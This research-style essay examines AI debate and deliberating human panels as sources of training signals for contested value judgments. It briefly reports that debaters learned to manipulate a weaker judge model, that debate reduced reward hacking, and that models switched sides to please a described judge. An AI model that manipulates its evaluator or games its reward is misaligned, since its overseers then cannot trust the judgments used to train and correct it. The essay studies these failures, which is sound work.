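Debaters do learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Wells and others in which training with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to manipulate the judge. It also cites Zachary Kenton and others, who found that debate training reduced reward hacking, in which a system earns reward without doing what its developers wanted. Debate may therefore still improve on a standard method that uses feedback from an AI. If a judge does lean toward harsher awards, trained debaters would probably learn to exploit that too, but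 nobody seems to have tested this.

### Swapping sides

A developer can check whether one side has a built-in advantage by having each system argue both sides of the same case. Suppose system A wins 70 percent of its debates when it argues for a high award and 50 percent when it argues for a low one. Its average is 60 percent, so it is a somewhat better debater than its opponent. The high side also wins 60 percent on average, since it wins 70 percent when A argues for it and 50 percent when the opponent does. Arguing for a high award therefore adds about 10 points to a debater's chance of winning. A developer who assigned A only to the high side would credit the whole 70 percent to A's skill.

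The two proposed awards should be equally far from what people privately favor. If the median private award is $1 million, one debater could argue for half that ($500,000) and the other for double ($2 million). Otherwise one side might win simply because its figure was closer to the judge's own view.

It would also help to use several cases that people had privately given the same punishment rating, such as 4 on the scale from 0 to 8. The developer could then change the defendant from a company to an equally wealthy person, or have the debaters argue over a rating of 3 or 5 instead of a dollar amount. If the side arguing for the higher number won more often only when the debate was about dollars, its advantage would come from the dollar scale rather than a general preference for severity. Repeating the test with mild cases would help separate a rhetorical asymmetry from polarization, as it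 would with juries.

The high side could win consistently because it has better reasons, so its wins would not prove that the judges were making a mistake. To investigate, the developer could record each judge's initial view, then show some judges the debate and others a neutral summary of both sides' points. If the summary moved judges as far as the debate did, the reasons themselves would probably be responsible, rather than the debaters' presentation.

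### Debates on moral questions

The closest existing experiment is by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. They ran debates on 145 moral and opinion questions with no checkable answer, such as whether to break a promise to obey the law, or whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. The debaters were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, all of which are now old models.

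In one version, the debaters wrote their arguments simultaneously, each model argued both positions, and the researchers swapped the order in which the judge saw the arguments. This produced 24 decisions on each question. On average, the position the judge chose more often won 84.5 percent of them, compared with about 58 percent if the judge had chosen at random. So the position being defended usually mattered more than which model defended it or how well.

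Carro and colleagues plausibly suggest that the judge's prior beliefs played a large part, but one position may also have been easier to defend. Many of the dilemmas came from a collection that included easy cases, and the researchers dropped every question on which any of the four debaters gave inconsistent answers, which probably removed some of the hardest ones. They didn't ask the judge for its own view before each debate, so the results can't show how much was due to the judge's bias and how much to one side having the stronger argument.

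When the debaters took turns instead of writing simultaneously, the judge favored whoever spoke second in all but one of the pairings. A developer who swapped sides but not speaking order could mistake this for an advantage of one side.

The debaters also adapted to their audience. Before some debates, the researchers described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's own stance and let the model choose which side to defend. The models often switched to the side the judge was likely to prefer, but rarely switched when they had no description of the judge. This supports the concern about letting systems choose their side, although the models were following a prompt and had not learned the strategy from debate training.

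Models were more persuasive when they defended positions they already held. If two copies of a model share a view on punishment, the copy that argues for that view may therefore have an advantage, and swapping sides would not remove that advantage from the final answer. The researchers used no human judges, so it is unclear whether people would favor one side as consistently as the model did.

### What discussion adds

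Human judges have answered factual questions more accurately after hearing both sides. In a 2026 study, Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, but questioning a single AI consultant that argued for one answer, whether right or wrong, did not improve it.

Some participants then discussed the debate in groups of two to four, with a neutral coordinator. The arguments in the debate had helped, but discussing them seems to have added little, since accuracy was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after. The researchers also combined people's votes without any discussion, which gave 62.5 percent, or 65.3 percent when more confident people's votes counted for more. They conclude that voting brought the largest gains, but that is partly because the voting figures started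 lower. All the methods ended within about three points of one another.

Model judges gained from discussion only under some conditions. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on an answer, their accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models, with different personas, improved from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) also supports using varied models. It reports that small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judged better after deliberating than when the researchers only combined their answers.

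Questions about contested values have no agreed correct answers, but reasons still matter. A panel member may not know that a penalty would close a factory, or may never have thought about how a rule affects people with a particular disability. Someone else can point this out, and a developer who collects only first impressions won't learn what people would have thought after hearing it.

People may also accept a rule more readily if it comes from a fair discussion. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) makes a similar argument for deliberative polls, in which a representative sample of citizens answers questions privately, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts and then answers privately again. People who disagree about taxes or voting rules could still agree that this is a legitimate way to change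 someone's mind. The argument is reasonable, but the researchers measured changes in opinion, not whether people outside the poll accepted the results.

Deliberative polls also show that discussion can bring people's views closer together. In the four polls that Hewitt and colleagues used, the standard deviation of participants' views fell by 0.13 points after deliberation, and the average gap between Democrats and Republicans fell by 0.31 points. These results don't contradict the Phoenix comparison, which concerned differences between group verdicts rather than between individuals. The polls also gave participants balanced materials and never required them to agree.

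Participants in a deliberative poll can learn from one another and still keep their own opinions, so a developer can get the information that discussion adds without training on a joint verdict.

### Current projects

Several projects already use collective judgments to guide AI systems, though none of them appears to train a model directly on verdicts that deliberating groups agreed on. The clearest example of how public opinion can guide a model's behavior is OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries privately ranked four possible answers to each prompt in a series and explained their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic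 content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI's researchers turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. After an internal review, the company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Guo and Wolfe (2026) write in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* that OpenAI keeps updating its systems to follow the document more closely, so the public's rankings can indirectly influence training.

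The 80 percent figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on human preference data. The model may have agreed with people partly because of that training, and not because the document matched their views. Nobody deliberated, so the rankings contain no severity shift, but they don't show how strongly people preferred one answer to another. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged each example without weighing broader tradeoffs, that it never asked them to check the final proposals, and that better methods would give them more time to deliberate.

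Other projects did include discussion. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* covers a deliberative poll on how chatbots should treat their users, with 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The organizers recorded opinions before and after the discussion. The lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* describes a later forum on AI agents that brought together Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal. Rob Sherman, a vice president at Meta, said that such forums help companies develop products that respond to public opinion. This is a less direct use of participants' answers than training a model on them.

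The Collective Intelligence Project, which advised the forum on AI agents, also runs public evaluations of AI models. In *Democracy and AI*, the organization says these evaluations influenced how developers tuned and released models in 2025. The claim is self-reported and would be more convincing with examples of what a developer changed.

Hewitt and colleagues used deliberated opinions to evaluate models rather than to train them. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six language models. Most discussed policy proposals from earlier deliberative polls, while a control group discussed travel. Conversations about the proposals tended to shift opinions in the same direction as the polls had, while conversations about travel did not. But the policy conversations did not bring people closer together, as the polls had. The researchers advise against training models to match the polls, because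 a model could produce the same changes of opinion by different means.

### Keeping more than the verdict

A developer, like a court, could record each panel member's private judgment before and after the discussion. For a panel of six, that means storing 13 numbers (six from before, six from after, and the group verdict) instead of one. The table shows what a developer could learn from the extra numbers.

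| Question | Verdict alone | Verdict and private judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Did the verdict differ from what members first favored? | Unknown | Compare the first private median with the verdict |
| Did members change their minds or only give in? | Unknown | Compare the second private median with the verdict |
| How much did members disagree? | Unknown | Look at the spread of private judgments |
| Would another panel reach the same verdict? | Unknown | Still unknown without a second panel |

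Suppose two six-member panels each rate how harmful a different answer is, from 0 to 8, and both agree on a 5. Everyone on the first panel had privately written 5, while the members of the second had written 1, 2, 5, 5, 7 and 8. A model trained on the verdicts would treat the two answers alike. A model trained on the private ratings could learn that people agree about the first answer and are sharply divided over the second, and could include that in its response to a user.

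A dataset that records only the most common verdict in each case hides any disagreement among jurors. In Wu's simulation, the most common decision in a case accounted for an average of 64.5 percent of the simulated jurors' answers, and only three of the 500 cases were unanimous. Some of the disagreement came from differences between the versions of a case.

Private judgments are also useful when they don't change. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's (2024) report on the Meta forum highlights opinions that participants kept after hearing the counterarguments. An opinion that survives a serious challenge may deserve more weight than one nobody has examined, but identifying such opinions requires a record from before the discussion.

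Developers can also reuse private judgments for purposes they did not foresee. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) draws on a 2023 UK experiment in which groups of about five people discussed policy questions in writing. Participants wrote down their opinions, chose among consensus statements that a language model had written, criticized them and then selected a final statement. Because the dataset included the opinions of all 1,034 participants, later researchers could study them separately from the group statements.

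Collecting all this takes more time, and writing down a private judgment first may make people less willing to change it. A developer could measure that effect by letting some panels start without a private vote. To learn how much panels differ from one another, which private judgments don't show, the developer could send perhaps one case in ten to a second panel. For dollar awards, half the average squared difference between the logarithms of the two verdicts estimates the variance between panels hearing the same case, which would show how far to trust a single verdict as a training signal.
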